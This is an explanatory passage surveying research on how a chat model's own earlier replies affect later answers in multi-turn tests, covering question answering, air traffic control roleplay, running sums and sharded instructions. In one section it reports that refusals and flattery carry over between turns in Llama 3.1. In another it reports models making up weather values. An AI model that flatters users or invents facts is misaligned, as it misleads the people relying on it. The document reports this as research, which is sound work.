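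SDNet answered the next question correctly with either history. It received only the last two turns, so a mistake soon dropped out of its input unless it had caused another one. This may be why the length of the conversation had little effect on how far its score dropped. When the history contained its own answers, SDNet's score on children's stories fell by 5.7 points in conversations of fewer than 12 turns (from 57.5 to 51.7) and by 6.8 points in those of more than 12 (from 62.1 to 55.3). If errors had kept accumulating, the drop should have been much larger in the long conversations. But the comparison is rough because the two groups contained different stories and questions, and Mandya and colleagues did not report the drop turn by turn.

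They then tried to repair the damage with scheduled sampling, which mixes a model's own outputs into its training input. This suits question answering better than open-ended writing, because the passage usually determines the correct answer whatever the history contains. Starting the mixing early in training barely helped. Training SDNet fully on correct histories first, then training it further with a coin flip deciding between the correct answer and its own, worked better. On children's stories, this raised F1 with its own answers in the history from 54.1 to 59.1, compared with 61.6 with correct answers. It closed nearly all of the gap in short conversations and about 70% in long ones.

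In the other four kinds of text, the same training closed only a fifth to two fifths of the gap. On literature, for example, it raised F1 from 64.0 to 65.1, compared with 69.7 when the history contained correct answers. The experiment had no control in which SDNet got the same amount of additional training with only correct histories, so some of the gain may have come from longer training.

The loss was larger on QuAC. In *Towards a more Robust Evaluation for Conversational Question Answering*, Siblini, Sayil and Kessaci (2021) tested two versions of BERT, a 2018 language model that reads text but does not generate it. The researchers gave both versions the earlier answers by marking the words in the passage that those answers had used. The two versions scored 63.4 and 64.4 when the correct answers were marked, but only 53.5 and 54.2 when their own answers were marked, about the same as plain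 BERT with no history (54.8).

Siblini and colleagues found that part of the benefit of the correct history came from a shortcut. Students rarely ask for the same information twice, so a program can do better by avoiding the words of earlier answers. When the researchers prevented plain BERT from reusing words from correct earlier answers, its F1 rose from 54.8 to 56.9, although it had no other information about the conversation. To test whether the two history-reading versions had learned this shortcut, the researchers marked the correct answer to the current question as if it had already been given. F1 fell from 63.4 to 41.7 in one version and from 64.4 to 40.7 in the other.

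The shortcut can cause errors when the history contains the program's own answers. If the program wrongly answers the second question with the sentence that answers the fifth, it will tend to avoid that sentence when it reaches the fifth question. The correct history also gave the program information about where the remaining answers were, which no program would have in actual use. The ten-point drop therefore includes both the loss of this information and the harm from mistakes.

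Gradually phasing in the program's own answers during training raised the better version's score from 54.2 to 58.1, but a simpler program that received the earlier questions without their answers scored 58.3. Jeong, Baek and colleagues found the same pattern in *Realistic Conversational Question Answering with Answer Selection based on Calibrated Confidence* (2023), when they retrained BERT under a common procedure. On QuAC, BERT scored 55.4 with no earlier answers and 55.8 with all of its own. Mandya and colleagues' repair also gave 55.8, and Siblini and colleagues' gave 54.2.

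Jeong and colleagues got a better result, 57.4, by deleting only the earlier answers the program had been uncertain about. With correct answers in the history, it scored 59.9. Apparently the program's right answers helped it about as much as its wrong answers hurt it. Deleting answers also caused some mistakes. In a conversation about the pop group Girls Aloud, the program correctly answered that they had written an autobiography, but the filter removed this from the history. When asked again what else they had done, the program repeated the autobiography.

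### Four programs in conversation with people

All these experiments kept the recorded questions. In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) instead had people talk to four programs. One was a plain version of BERT that read the last two turns. The other three were more elaborate. GraphFlow modeled the links between the question, the history and the passage as a network. HAM gave more weight to the most relevant earlier turns. ExCorD was trained partly on questions rewritten to make sense on their own.

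Online workers held 1,446 conversations with the programs about 100 passages from QuAC, producing 15,059 question-answer pairs. In each conversation, a worker asked 8 to 12 questions without seeing the passage, then read it and judged the answers. The workers tended to mark "cannot answer" as wrong without checking, and to accept any date as an answer to a question about time, so the researchers had two more people judge each answer and took the majority verdict.

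In the notation used earlier, with P for the passage and ~ for "drawn from", a live conversation follows two rules:

u_t ~ U(u_1, a_1, …, u_(t−1), a_(t−1))

a_t ~ π(P, u_1, a_1, …, u_(t−1), a_(t−1), u_t)

Now let q_t be the question in the recorded conversation and g_t the human's correct answer. Scoring with a reference history uses

a_t ~ π(P, q_1, g_1, …, q_(t−1), g_(t−1), q_t)

Scoring with predicted history, as Mandya and colleagues and Siblini and colleagues did, uses

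a_t ~ π(P, q_1, a_1, …, q_(t−1), a_(t−1), q_t)

In the last formula, the answers come from the program but the questions still come from the recording. Li and colleagues scored all four programs under each condition:

| Condition | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference history, F1 | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Predicted history, F1 | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Live conversation, % correct | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
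| Reference history, answerable questions only, F1 | 61.8 | 66.6 | 64.5 | 66.4 |
| Predicted history, answerable questions only, F1 | 52.7 | 54.5 | 54.6 | 59.2 |
| Live conversation, answerable questions only, % correct | 75.9 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 85.3 |

The live percentages cannot be compared directly with F1 scores. An open question such as "What else is interesting?" has many good answers, and those a human judge accepts may share few words with the references. The table therefore doesn't show whether the programs failed more often with live users than with reference histories. It can only show whether the programs rank in the same order under each condition.

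With reference histories, GraphFlow beat BERT by 1.7 points, but in live conversation BERT led by 1.6. This reversal is weak evidence on its own. Treating the questions as independent gives a standard error of about 0.9 points for the live difference, so chance could explain BERT's lead. On answerable questions alone, the reversal disappears and GraphFlow leads by more than 7 points.

BERT led overall because of the questions people asked it. Of those, 34.6% had no answer in the passage, compared with 20.6% for GraphFlow. BERT replied "cannot answer" to 42.3% of all its questions, which left people with little to follow up, while GraphFlow gave that reply to only 14.7%. BERT was correct on 95.2% of its unanswerable questions and GraphFlow on 72.5%. If both programs had received unanswerable questions at QuAC's own rate of 20.2%, GraphFlow would have led by 81.0% to 79.8%.

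So BERT's replies led people to ask more of the questions that BERT handled well. This effect cannot occur in a test with recorded questions. Whether it should count in BERT's favor depends on the purpose of the test, because a user who keeps hearing "cannot answer" may get few wrong answers but learn little.

Predicted history ranked the programs better than reference history. It placed BERT above GraphFlow overall, and on answerable questions it put all four programs in the same order as the live conversations. Reference histories put GraphFlow first on answerable questions, while people ranked it third. The match was poorer for individual passages. Li and colleagues checked how often each automatic method agreed with the human judges on which of two programs had done better on a passage. Agreement was below 70% for every method and lowest overall for reference histories.

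### Recorded questions that no longer fit

Predicted history can invalidate some of a test's questions, although it is the obvious fix for a test with reference histories. Li and colleagues read 100 QuAC conversations in which ExCorD's answers had replaced the human ones, and found that 23% of the questions had become invalid.

In one of these conversations, about the band Testament, the student asks whether there are any other interesting aspects. The teacher answers that Steve Di Giorgio returned to the band, and the student asks what happened following "this change in crew". ExCorD instead answered the first question with the departure of the bassist Greg Christian. In the predicted history, "this change" refers to Christian leaving, but the reference answer still describes what followed Di Giorgio's return. A program that correctly interprets "this change" from its own history will lose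 marks. This goes beyond covariate shift, because the right answer has changed along with the input.

Changed answers of this kind made up 16.9% of the invalid questions. In 44.0%, a pronoun or phrase no longer had anything to refer to. For example, in the original dialogue a student asks for the band Frenzal Rhomb's first song, the teacher names "Punch in the Face", and the student asks how it fared. ExCorD had replied to the first question that it could not answer, so "it" referred to nothing in the history. The remaining 39.1% were incoherent, such as a question about Billy Graham's mumps diagnosis when nobody had yet mentioned mumps. The passage may still contain the answer, but a person in that conversation would be unlikely to ask the question.

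Many of the lost references arose without a mistake by the program. In 37.0% of the questions with a lost reference, ExCorD had given a different but correct answer to an open question, and in 13.6% the human's answer was longer and the next question referred to the extra part. In the rest, ExCorD had given a wrong answer (39.8%) or incorrectly replied that there was no answer (9.5%). Predicted history can therefore lower a program's score merely because the program answered differently from the teacher.

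Li and colleagues tried to fix the questions automatically. They ran a coreference program, which works out what a pronoun or phrase refers to, on each question twice, once with the human answers in the history and once with the tested model's answers. If the results differed, they replaced the pronoun with the name from the recorded conversation. For example, "How did it fare?" would become "How did Punch in the Face fare?"

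The scores hardly differed from those with plain predicted history. BERT went from 54.6 to 54.5, GraphFlow from 49.6 to 48.2, HAM from 57.2 to 57.3 and ExCorD from 61.2 to 61.9. The programs' ranking stayed the same. Agreement with the human judges improved for most pairs of programs, but not when GraphFlow was compared with HAM or ExCorD. In a second version, the researchers replaced the faulty questions with standalone ones written by people. The scores fell slightly further and usually agreed less well with the judges, partly because the longer questions added details that confused the programs.

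The small effect doesn't prove that invalid questions were harmless, because the method repaired few of them. Lost references affected about 10% of all questions. The method found 72% of these and correctly rewrote 68% of the ones it found as standalone questions, so it repaired only about 5% of all questions. Some of the other rewrites were nonsense, such as a question about whether the police had arrested the record producer Phil Spector "for doing this", which ended in "for doing pulled". Even after a good rewrite, the user oddly mentions information that the program never supplied, such as a song title.

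Each recorded question was a response to the teacher's answers, so changing only the assistant's side of the script leaves the user reacting to answers that are no longer in the history. Such a history may be as unlike real use as the reference history it replaced. This is the policy mismatch that Cheng and colleagues described. A real student who learned nothing about the first song would probably have asked something else. A test needs live users or a user simulator to include that reaction.

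BERT's fall from 63.2 to 54.6 may therefore come partly from mistakes that led to others, partly from losing the hints in the human answers, and partly from questions that no longer fitted the conversation. The experiments don't separate these causes, so the fall doesn't measure compounding error alone.

### The same comparison with later models

Language models that write free text replaced these programs, but tests continued to supply correct answers. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad set of tests, includes QuAC and puts at least two recorded question-answer pairs in the prompt before the question the model must answer. *MultiVerse* (2025), a benchmark of conversations about images, also uses correct histories by default, to compare models fairly. Its designers added a second setting that uses each model's own replies, because a fixed history may suit the style and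 ability of some models better than others.

In *CoDi*, Huber, Einolghozati and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on CoQA and QuAC with models of up to 7 billion parameters. All the models they tested in both conditions did worse with their own answers in the history, but by very different amounts. On QuAC, the F1 of Phi-3, a general-purpose model with 3.8 billion parameters, fell from 34.6 to 16.2. The F1 of a 7-billion-parameter model that Huber and colleagues had trained on a million synthetic question-answering conversations fell only from 39.6 to 37.4.

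On CoQA, where recall was the only metric, Phi-3's score fell from 89.0 with the correct answers in the history to 78.8 with its own. Its average answer also shrank from 89 words to 16. A long answer is more likely to contain the reference words by chance, so some of the drop in recall may come from shorter answers rather than lower accuracy.

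## Giving a model its own replies or correct ones

Each earlier reply in a chat model's history also serves as an example of how to reply. Correct replies can therefore help both by keeping the model's early mistakes out of its input and by showing it what a good answer looks like. In several experiments, researchers changed only the assistant's replies and found large effects on some tasks and none on others.

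### Correct replies as examples

*MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on 168 conversations with a total of 1,170 turns. In the recollection task, the model has to keep to something from the first turn, such as an instruction to start every reply with a word beginning with "c". In the expansion task, each turn asks for something different about the same document. In the refinement task, each turn adds a condition to the earlier instructions.

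For five models, the researchers repeated these tasks with correct replies in the history, which were replies by GPT-4 that people had checked. The scores are out of 10:

| Task and history | GPT-4 | Vicuna-13B | Qwen-14B | Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recollection, own replies | 9.71 | 4.64 | 4.43 | 5.25 | 3.21 |
| Recollection, correct replies | 9.89 | 7.32 | 7.00 | 7.29 | 7.11 |
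| Expansion, own replies | 9.07 | 6.70 | 7.58 | 6.98 | 7.42 |
| Expansion, correct replies | 9.20 | 6.87 | 7.63 | 7.02 | 7.47 |
| Refinement, own replies | 7.85 | 6.37 | 6.11 | 6.58 | 6.77 |
| Refinement, correct replies | 7.86 | 7.15 | 6.95 | 7.38 | 7.17 |

The four smaller models gained 2.0 to 3.9 points on recollection and 0.4 to 0.8 on refinement, but almost nothing on expansion. GPT-4 gained very little on any task, which Kwan and colleagues attribute to its making few errors. But GPT-4 had also written the correct replies, so its two histories were probably much alike, and the comparison is weak evidence of how it would react to bad replies.

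A further experiment, in which the models sorted documents into categories, gives better evidence. Vicuna-13B put 75% of documents in the right category when given each one alone, and 81% when the history contained other documents with correct labels. With random labels in the history, it got 62% right after four and 28% after nine. GPT-4 scored 93% on single documents, 98% after correct labels, 96% after four random labels and 82% after nine.

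One document's category doesn't depend on another's, so a wrong label doesn't give the model a false fact to build on. The random labels must have hurt performance by serving as examples. Even correct labels could mislead the weaker models. Vicuna's score fell to 70% when all the earlier documents belonged to one category and the current document belonged to another.

Models also copy the form of correct replies. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), which tests models that process video and sound, put the correct answers into the history. This could raise scores, though not always by much. The models quickly adopted the format of the correct answers, which were usually shorter than the models' own, but made little use of the content.

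Kwan and colleagues also read 200 replies to see what had gone wrong. For each of the five models and each type of task, they chose the ten replies with the largest drop from the single-turn score. In 96 of these replies (48%), errors earlier in the conversation had misdirected the model. Typically, the model had picked the wrong paragraph of a document at the first turn and then applied each new instruction to that paragraph. In another 99 (49.5%), the model had ignored an earlier instruction. The remaining 5 were mistakes by the grader.

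The researchers picked the largest drops, so the 48% figure doesn't measure the share of ordinary failures that come from earlier errors. The two main categories may also overlap. If a model once forgets to start with a "c", the incorrect reply stays in the history and serves as an example for the next one. Correct replies helped most on recollection, where the usual failure is to ignore an earlier instruction, so some of the 99 cases may also have been carried-over errors.

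### A controller that kept answering "Roger"

A larger experiment used the radio exchange from a real flight, a tour of San Francisco Bay in a small Cessna. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) divided the exchange into 36 turns and had nine models play the controller. Six were open models with 7 to 47 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The pilot's messages were the same in every conversation. In half of the conversations, the history included the model's own replies. In the other half, the model still wrote a reply for scoring, but the history included the real controller's words instead.

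Each model ran under five different prompts. The first was an instruction to act as a controller and use standard phrases, the second added the local setting, and the third added priorities such as safety. The fourth contained strict rules and a list of permitted radio frequencies. The fifth contained a script of 31 expected pilot calls and the response to each. In half of the conversations, the prompt also included the transcript of another flight as a worked example. Three runs of every combination produced 540 conversations and 19,440 replies.

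The main score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a reply shares, in the same order, with the real controller's reply. It runs from 0 to 1. These are averages over the nine models:

| Prompt | No example, own replies | No example, real replies | Example, own replies | Example, real replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: role only | 0.216 | 0.209 | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| 2: local setting | 0.217 | 0.214 | 0.243 | 0.230 |
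| 3: priorities | 0.219 | 0.212 | 0.243 | 0.224 |
| 4: strict rules | 0.209 | 0.220 | 0.216 | 0.238 |
| 5: scripted responses | 0.167 | 0.218 | 0.159 | 0.224 |

Under the first three prompts, the models did as well with their own replies in the history as with the real ones, or slightly better. Under the fifth prompt, the real replies raised the score from 0.159 to 0.224 with the worked example and from 0.167 to 0.218 without it. All nine models improved, by an average of 0.057. Over all five prompts, the gain was 0.010, and four of the nine models did not improve. A test with only one of the light prompts would have shown no benefit from the real replies.

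Ghazanfari and colleagues trace the low scores under the fifth prompt to a loop. The models often answered with just "Roger" (radio for "message received") when the pilot needed an instruction, and each "Roger" in the history made another more likely. At turn 24, for example, the pilot confirmed that the plane would stay at or below 1,400 feet, and the real controller ended radar service and sent the pilot to Hayward tower. A model with its own earlier replies in the history answered "Roger", as it had on the turns just before, but when the history held the real controller's replies, the same model sent the pilot to Hayward tower and gave the right frequency.

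When the history contained the models' own replies, the average score also fell during the first ten turns and never recovered. With the real replies, it stayed level for all 36 turns. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tendency in models that carry out tasks over many steps. These models imitate their own previous responses as if someone had supplied them as examples, and in the same situation, the imitation is stronger when the context is longer.

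However, the prompt contributed heavily to the loop. The fifth prompt prescribes only "Roger" for 15 of the 31 pilot calls in its script, including the call at turn 24. The model was following its instructions when it answered "Roger", and it departed from them when the history contained the real replies. The real history therefore helped partly by overriding a bad prompt. Bare acknowledgements don't always lead a model to repeat them. When Li and colleagues filled conversations with the word "Acknowledged", final answers improved slightly on average.

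The prompt was the same in both conditions, so the earlier replies made a difference. But the experiment doesn't show how much harm a single early "Roger" does, because the real history replaced all the replies at once. Measuring that would require replacing just one "Roger" and checking whether the next reply changed.

The pilot's calls are fixed, so they may not fit the model's replies, as with QuAC's recorded questions. A real pilot who asked for a clearance and heard only "Roger" would ask again. Ghazanfari and colleagues believe their setup understates the harm from early errors, because nobody challenges a wrong instruction. The loop may also last longer than it would in a live exchange, where a repeated request could prompt the model to break out of it.

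The real controller's replies also led the models to invent more information. GPT-5.5 graded a selection of the models' replies from 1 to 5, and the grade for avoiding invented information fell from 2.9 with the models' own replies in the history to 2.4 with the real ones. The real controller had read out winds, air-pressure settings and the codes of recorded airport bulletins. The models imitated this but had no instruments to read, so they made up the values. A history written by someone with more information than the model can encourage it to state details it was never given.

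The average overall grade was also slightly lower with the real replies, by 0.078 points, a difference that chance could explain. But GPT-5.5 graded only the 25 replies in each configuration that were closest to the real controller's. Those 25 probably included few of the bare "Rogers", so the grades may not reflect much of the benefit of the real history.

### Errors planted in a running sum

The histories in these experiments differed in wording, length and style as well as in correctness. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by using a task in which every reply is a single number. The model receives a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names one word, and the model adds that word's value to a running total and replies with the new total. If the user names "alarm" (88) and then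 "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Suppose the model wrongly replies 80 to "alarm" and then 49 to "coach". The second reply counts as correct, since 80 − 31 = 49. One mistake therefore doesn't make all the later answers count as wrong, so a falling score means the model is making new mistakes.

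All but the smallest models were almost always right at the first turn. A model that stayed at 99% accuracy on each turn would have a 50% chance of getting through 69 turns without a mistake, because ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, had a less than 50% chance of getting through 15. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the conversation went on. The length of the input or the errors in it could have caused this.

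To separate the effect of conversation length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones. They controlled what share of these answers was wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any drop from the first turn when every earlier answer is correct is due to the length of the conversation, and any further drop as the share of wrong answers grows is due to the errors.

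With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, but larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Errors in the history made even these large models less accurate, and their accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its input, since a model continues the pattern it sees even when that pattern is one of mistakes.

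In this experiment, the error rate depended on the share of bad replies in the whole history, whereas the two-state model of conversation includes only whether the last reply was good or bad. A chat model that behaves this way could get steadily worse, since each new error raises the chance of the next. When the researchers kept only the most recent turns in the input, the models stayed accurate for longer. This works for a running sum, because the model needs only the last total from earlier turns, but it would fail in a conversation that depends on earlier details.

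The planted histories are also more extreme than most real ones. A model that is right 99% of the time would hardly ever produce a history in which half of the answers are wrong. In practice, the harm done by the first few errors matters most, and an experiment with high error rates can exaggerate it. To check more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs of models that search the web, shop online or act in a simulated household. They estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning, but they acknowledge that judging which steps were correct is subjective.

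### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the running-sum task. Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models in thinking mode. In this mode, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and software drops that reasoning from the input for later turns. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

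The researchers offer two possible reasons. Training with reinforcement learning may make a model aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The models also seemed to think about each turn afresh, and their written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. A model can work out the total without those answers because the user's messages contain all the words and values.

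Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not have the same effect, and they still got worse as errors in the history increased. When prompted to check the previous total before answering, they improved at first, but the extra text soon filled the space available for input. Qwen3 models in thinking mode gained almost nothing from this prompt and sometimes made mistakes during the check.

Reasoning models are less robust when the earlier text is about the problem they have to solve. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models problems together with a wrong solution and told them to verify it before writing their own. On 13 hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 54.8% without the wrong solution to 31.3% with it, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 51.9% to 18.8%. The strongest models lost much less. GPT-5 fell from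 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94.2% to 90.4%. On some other problem sets, these two lost no accuracy.

The wrong solutions also affected how the models approached a problem. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. Each solution has a tree structure, so the researchers could count the changes needed to turn one solution into another. After seeing a wrong solution, the models wrote solutions closer to it than the ones they wrote without seeing one. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tasks. When the models recognized the error themselves, some recovered fully, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse.

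Qwen3-32B loses much of its accuracy when shown a wrong solution, even though its model family ignored wrong answers in the running-sum task. The results probably differ because the model could solve the running sum without its earlier answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues told it to examine the wrong solution. A user who asks a model to revise its last answer is also telling it to examine an earlier solution.

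The main experiment in *Contextual Drag* does not directly test the effect of a model's own earlier turns, because the wrong solutions came from a few selected models and were placed in the prompt. In a smaller experiment, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous attempt, and its accuracy gradually fell. Accuracy rose when it instead wrote several independent solutions and the most common answer was taken as final. Ye and colleagues' result for Kimi K2.5 also suggests that reasoning does not always prevent these failures. Even in reasoning mode, that model did much worse on revised plans with its own replies than with GPT-5.5's.

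### When a bad reply carries over

A model's own replies matter most when an early bad reply is easy to copy and nothing in the user's next message corrects it. "Roger" is very easy to copy because it fits almost any radio call. But in the expansion task of *MT-Eval*, each turn called for a different kind of answer, and it hardly mattered whether the history contained the model's own replies or correct ones.

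How much a bad reply affects later ones also depends on what is wrong with it. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) kept the current question fixed and varied whether the model had just shown a certain behavior. With Llama 3.1, invented facts carried over only weakly, while refusals and flattery carried over more. This is probably because a model can refuse any request in much the same words, but a made-up fact about one subject seldom fits the next question.

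The effect of a correction is clearest in a simple counting experiment in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026). Qwen3-8B processed a series of records without reasoning and had to number each reply. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still off by 10 about twenty steps later. When each new message began with the last correct number, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs.

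This carry-over differs from the kind Sinha and colleagues measured. Their scoring would treat adding 1 to a wrong count as a correct update, and the model had instructions to carry the count forward. Serval shows that a wrong value persists, but not that it causes new mistakes. The experiment also leaves open whether reasoning would help, because the model never ran in thinking mode.

One correction may not be enough. In another of Serval's experiments, irrelevant text before every message made the model lose count. After its first error, the model received one reminder of the correct number. In 8 of the 15 runs that allowed a comparison, it then counted correctly for at least five steps, but in 4 of those 8 it later made another error. In 5 runs it never recovered. The wrong numbers were still in the transcript, and the model often continued counting from them. With a reminder before every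 message, it made no counting errors in 20 runs.

Correcting the model's reply in the history can make its later replies worse, the opposite effect from a correction by the user. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied models that use software to fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. They stopped 319 runs after a wrong entry and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. With the original history, these models got 50% of the next few entries right. When the researchers rewrote the history to show the correct entry but left the wrong one in the grid, the models got 44% right.

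The rewritten history described an action that nobody had taken. When the researchers instead left the mistake in the history and added a user message that pointed it out and gave the correct value, the models got 66% right, compared with 51% after a neutral message of the same length.

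## Tasks revealed over several turns, and what happens when the model's replies are blanked

In May 2025, Laban and colleagues published their experiment in which a simulated user reveals an instruction piece by piece. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) mention concerns about the age of the tested models, but the award committee considered the conclusions still relevant to newer ones.

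The drop in scores that Laban and colleagues found has several possible causes. Later experiments kept the user's messages but blanked the model's own replies, which gives a rough estimate of how much those replies contribute to the drop.

### From one instruction to a conversation

Laban and colleagues call the pieces of an instruction shards, and the method sharding. They took complete instructions from existing single-turn tests and used GPT-4o to split each one into separate items of information, reworded as things a user might say. The first shard always states the overall aim, and the others make sense in any order. The researchers then ran each instruction ten times in its original form, ten times with all the shards in one message, and ten times with the shards shuffled within that message. They discarded an instruction if either version made from shards scored less than 80% of the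 original's score. Two of the researchers checked and edited the remaining instructions by hand.

This produced about 600 instructions for six tasks: writing Python functions (Code), turning questions into database queries (Database), writing calls to software tools (Actions), solving school arithmetic problems (Math), captioning tables (Data-to-Text), and writing summaries, with citations, of about twenty documents (Summary).

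On the first four tasks, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the pieces of the instruction, picks one that fits the model's last reply, and rephrases it. Another component checks whether each reply contains an answer, and software scores any answer found. The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or no pieces remain. A model can therefore make several attempts in a conversation but only one when it gets the whole instruction at once, which should give it an advantage in the conversation.

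One of the math problems concerns a boy, Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. Eight snowballs melt per hour, so his pile grows by 20 − 8 = 12 per hour, and he needs 60/12 = 5 hours. In the conversation, the user reveals this in five pieces:

1. The user asks how long Jay needs to get ready for the snowball fight.
2. The fight is against his sister.
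3. He makes 20 snowballs per hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

A model that answers after piece 4 gives 60/20 = 3 hours, which is reasonable at that point. When the user then mentions the melting, a model that starts again from the user's facts gets 5 hours. A model that adjusts its earlier answer might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and take 24/20 = 1.2 hours to replace, for a total of 4.2. This is too low because snowballs also melt during the extra time.

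The repair example is invented, but Laban and colleagues recorded a similar failure. A user asked Llama-3.1-8B for a calorie count, and the model's first reply described four pastries the user had never mentioned. When the real details arrived, the model interpreted them correctly but also kept updating the ones it had invented. Its final answer gave the calories for the mini blueberry muffins alone, although the user had asked for the total.

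### How far scores fell

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, ten times on each instruction in each form, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores fell for every model and on nearly every task. GPT-4.1, for example, went from 93.0 to 46.0 on Database and from 91.7 to 70.7 on Math. The average drop was 39%. This figure averages relative losses, so a fall from 20 to 10 counts as much as a fall from 90 to 45. That makes it larger than the fall from 90% to 65% that the researchers also report.

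Rewording the instructions explains little of this. When models received all the pieces as a bulleted list in a single message, they averaged 95.1% of their score with the original instruction. The three weakest models lost 8% to 14% in this control, which suggests they were more sensitive to the wording.

Splitting the information into fewer pieces did not help much. In a further experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse even when the user split the information between just two messages. The performance of the two reasoning models in the main experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as that of the others. Their replies were about a third longer on average, and long replies leave more room for the model to assume things the user never said.

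### Aptitude and unreliability

Because each model attempted each instruction ten times, Laban and colleagues could compare its good runs with its bad ones. For the scores S_1 to S_10 on one instruction, they define

average performance = (S_1 + S_2 + … + S_10) / 10

aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

Laban and colleagues then averaged each measure over all instructions. Aptitude was 16% lower in conversations than with complete instructions, while unreliability was 112% higher. The gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction was about 50 points. They concluded that models in conversation mostly lose reliability and only a little ability.

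But on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, where each run scores either 0 or 100, these measures count most declines as lost reliability. A model that solves a problem in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it solves the problem in only six, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability is also 100. Aptitude falls only if nearly every run fails. The result therefore shows that models could still solve most of the problems in some of their attempts, not that an ordinary attempt was nearly as good as before.

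Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the model's choice of words, did little to make conversations more reliable. At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most probable token. When GPT-4o received complete instructions, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In conversations, its unreliability stayed around 30 even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. Small numerical differences in the computation can still change a token, and Laban and colleagues suggest that one different token in an early reply can change the course of the rest of the conversation.

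### Why the drop has more than one possible cause

When a complete instruction is split across several turns, the model receives the information gradually and its own replies enter its history. The input also contains more messages, and on some tasks a simulator chooses their order and wording. The 39% drop combines the effects of all these changes.

Some findings suggest that the model's own replies contribute to the failures. On Code and Math, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. However, the model has more information later in the conversation, and the conversations may have differed in difficulty. Answers also grew longer with each attempt, as if the model were adding to its old answer instead of replacing it. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written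 from complete instructions.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the user repeated everything in one last message. The scores below are averages over Code, Database, Actions and Math:

| Form of the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Pieces over several turns, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

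In the last row, the final message contains all the pieces, yet the models scored 14 to 18 points lower than when they received the pieces in one message with no earlier conversation. Something in the earlier conversation must have caused the difference. The model's own replies are a likely cause, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the user's scattered messages or the longer input.

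Scores changed little on a seventh task, translation from German, in which the user supplied two more sentences at each turn. GPT-4o-mini scored 43.4 with all the sentences in one message and 42.1 over several turns, and GPT-4o scored 38.5 and 40.9. A new sentence rarely changes the right translation of the earlier ones, so the model has little to guess or revise. The expansion task in *MT-Eval*, where correct earlier replies hardly helped, is similar in this respect.

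### The intent-mismatch explanation

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a rival account in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the problem lies in communication between user and model, and that guessing early is a rational response to training that rewards helpful answers and penalizes evasive ones. Difficulty arises when the user does not comment on the guess. In these simulations, the user usually just supplies the next piece of information, which the model may take as confirmation even when the user meant it as a correction.

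Liu and colleagues express the idea with a formula. C is the conversation so far, I is a possible intention of the user, and R is a reply:

P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) × P(I | C)

P(R | I) describes how well the model carries out a task once the intention is clear, and P(I | C) describes how well it infers the intention from the conversation. On this account, a model that gets lost can still do the task but has misjudged what the user wants. Liu and colleagues note that strong and weak models alike kept about 60% of their scores in Laban and colleagues' results, and take this as a sign that larger models will not solve the problem.

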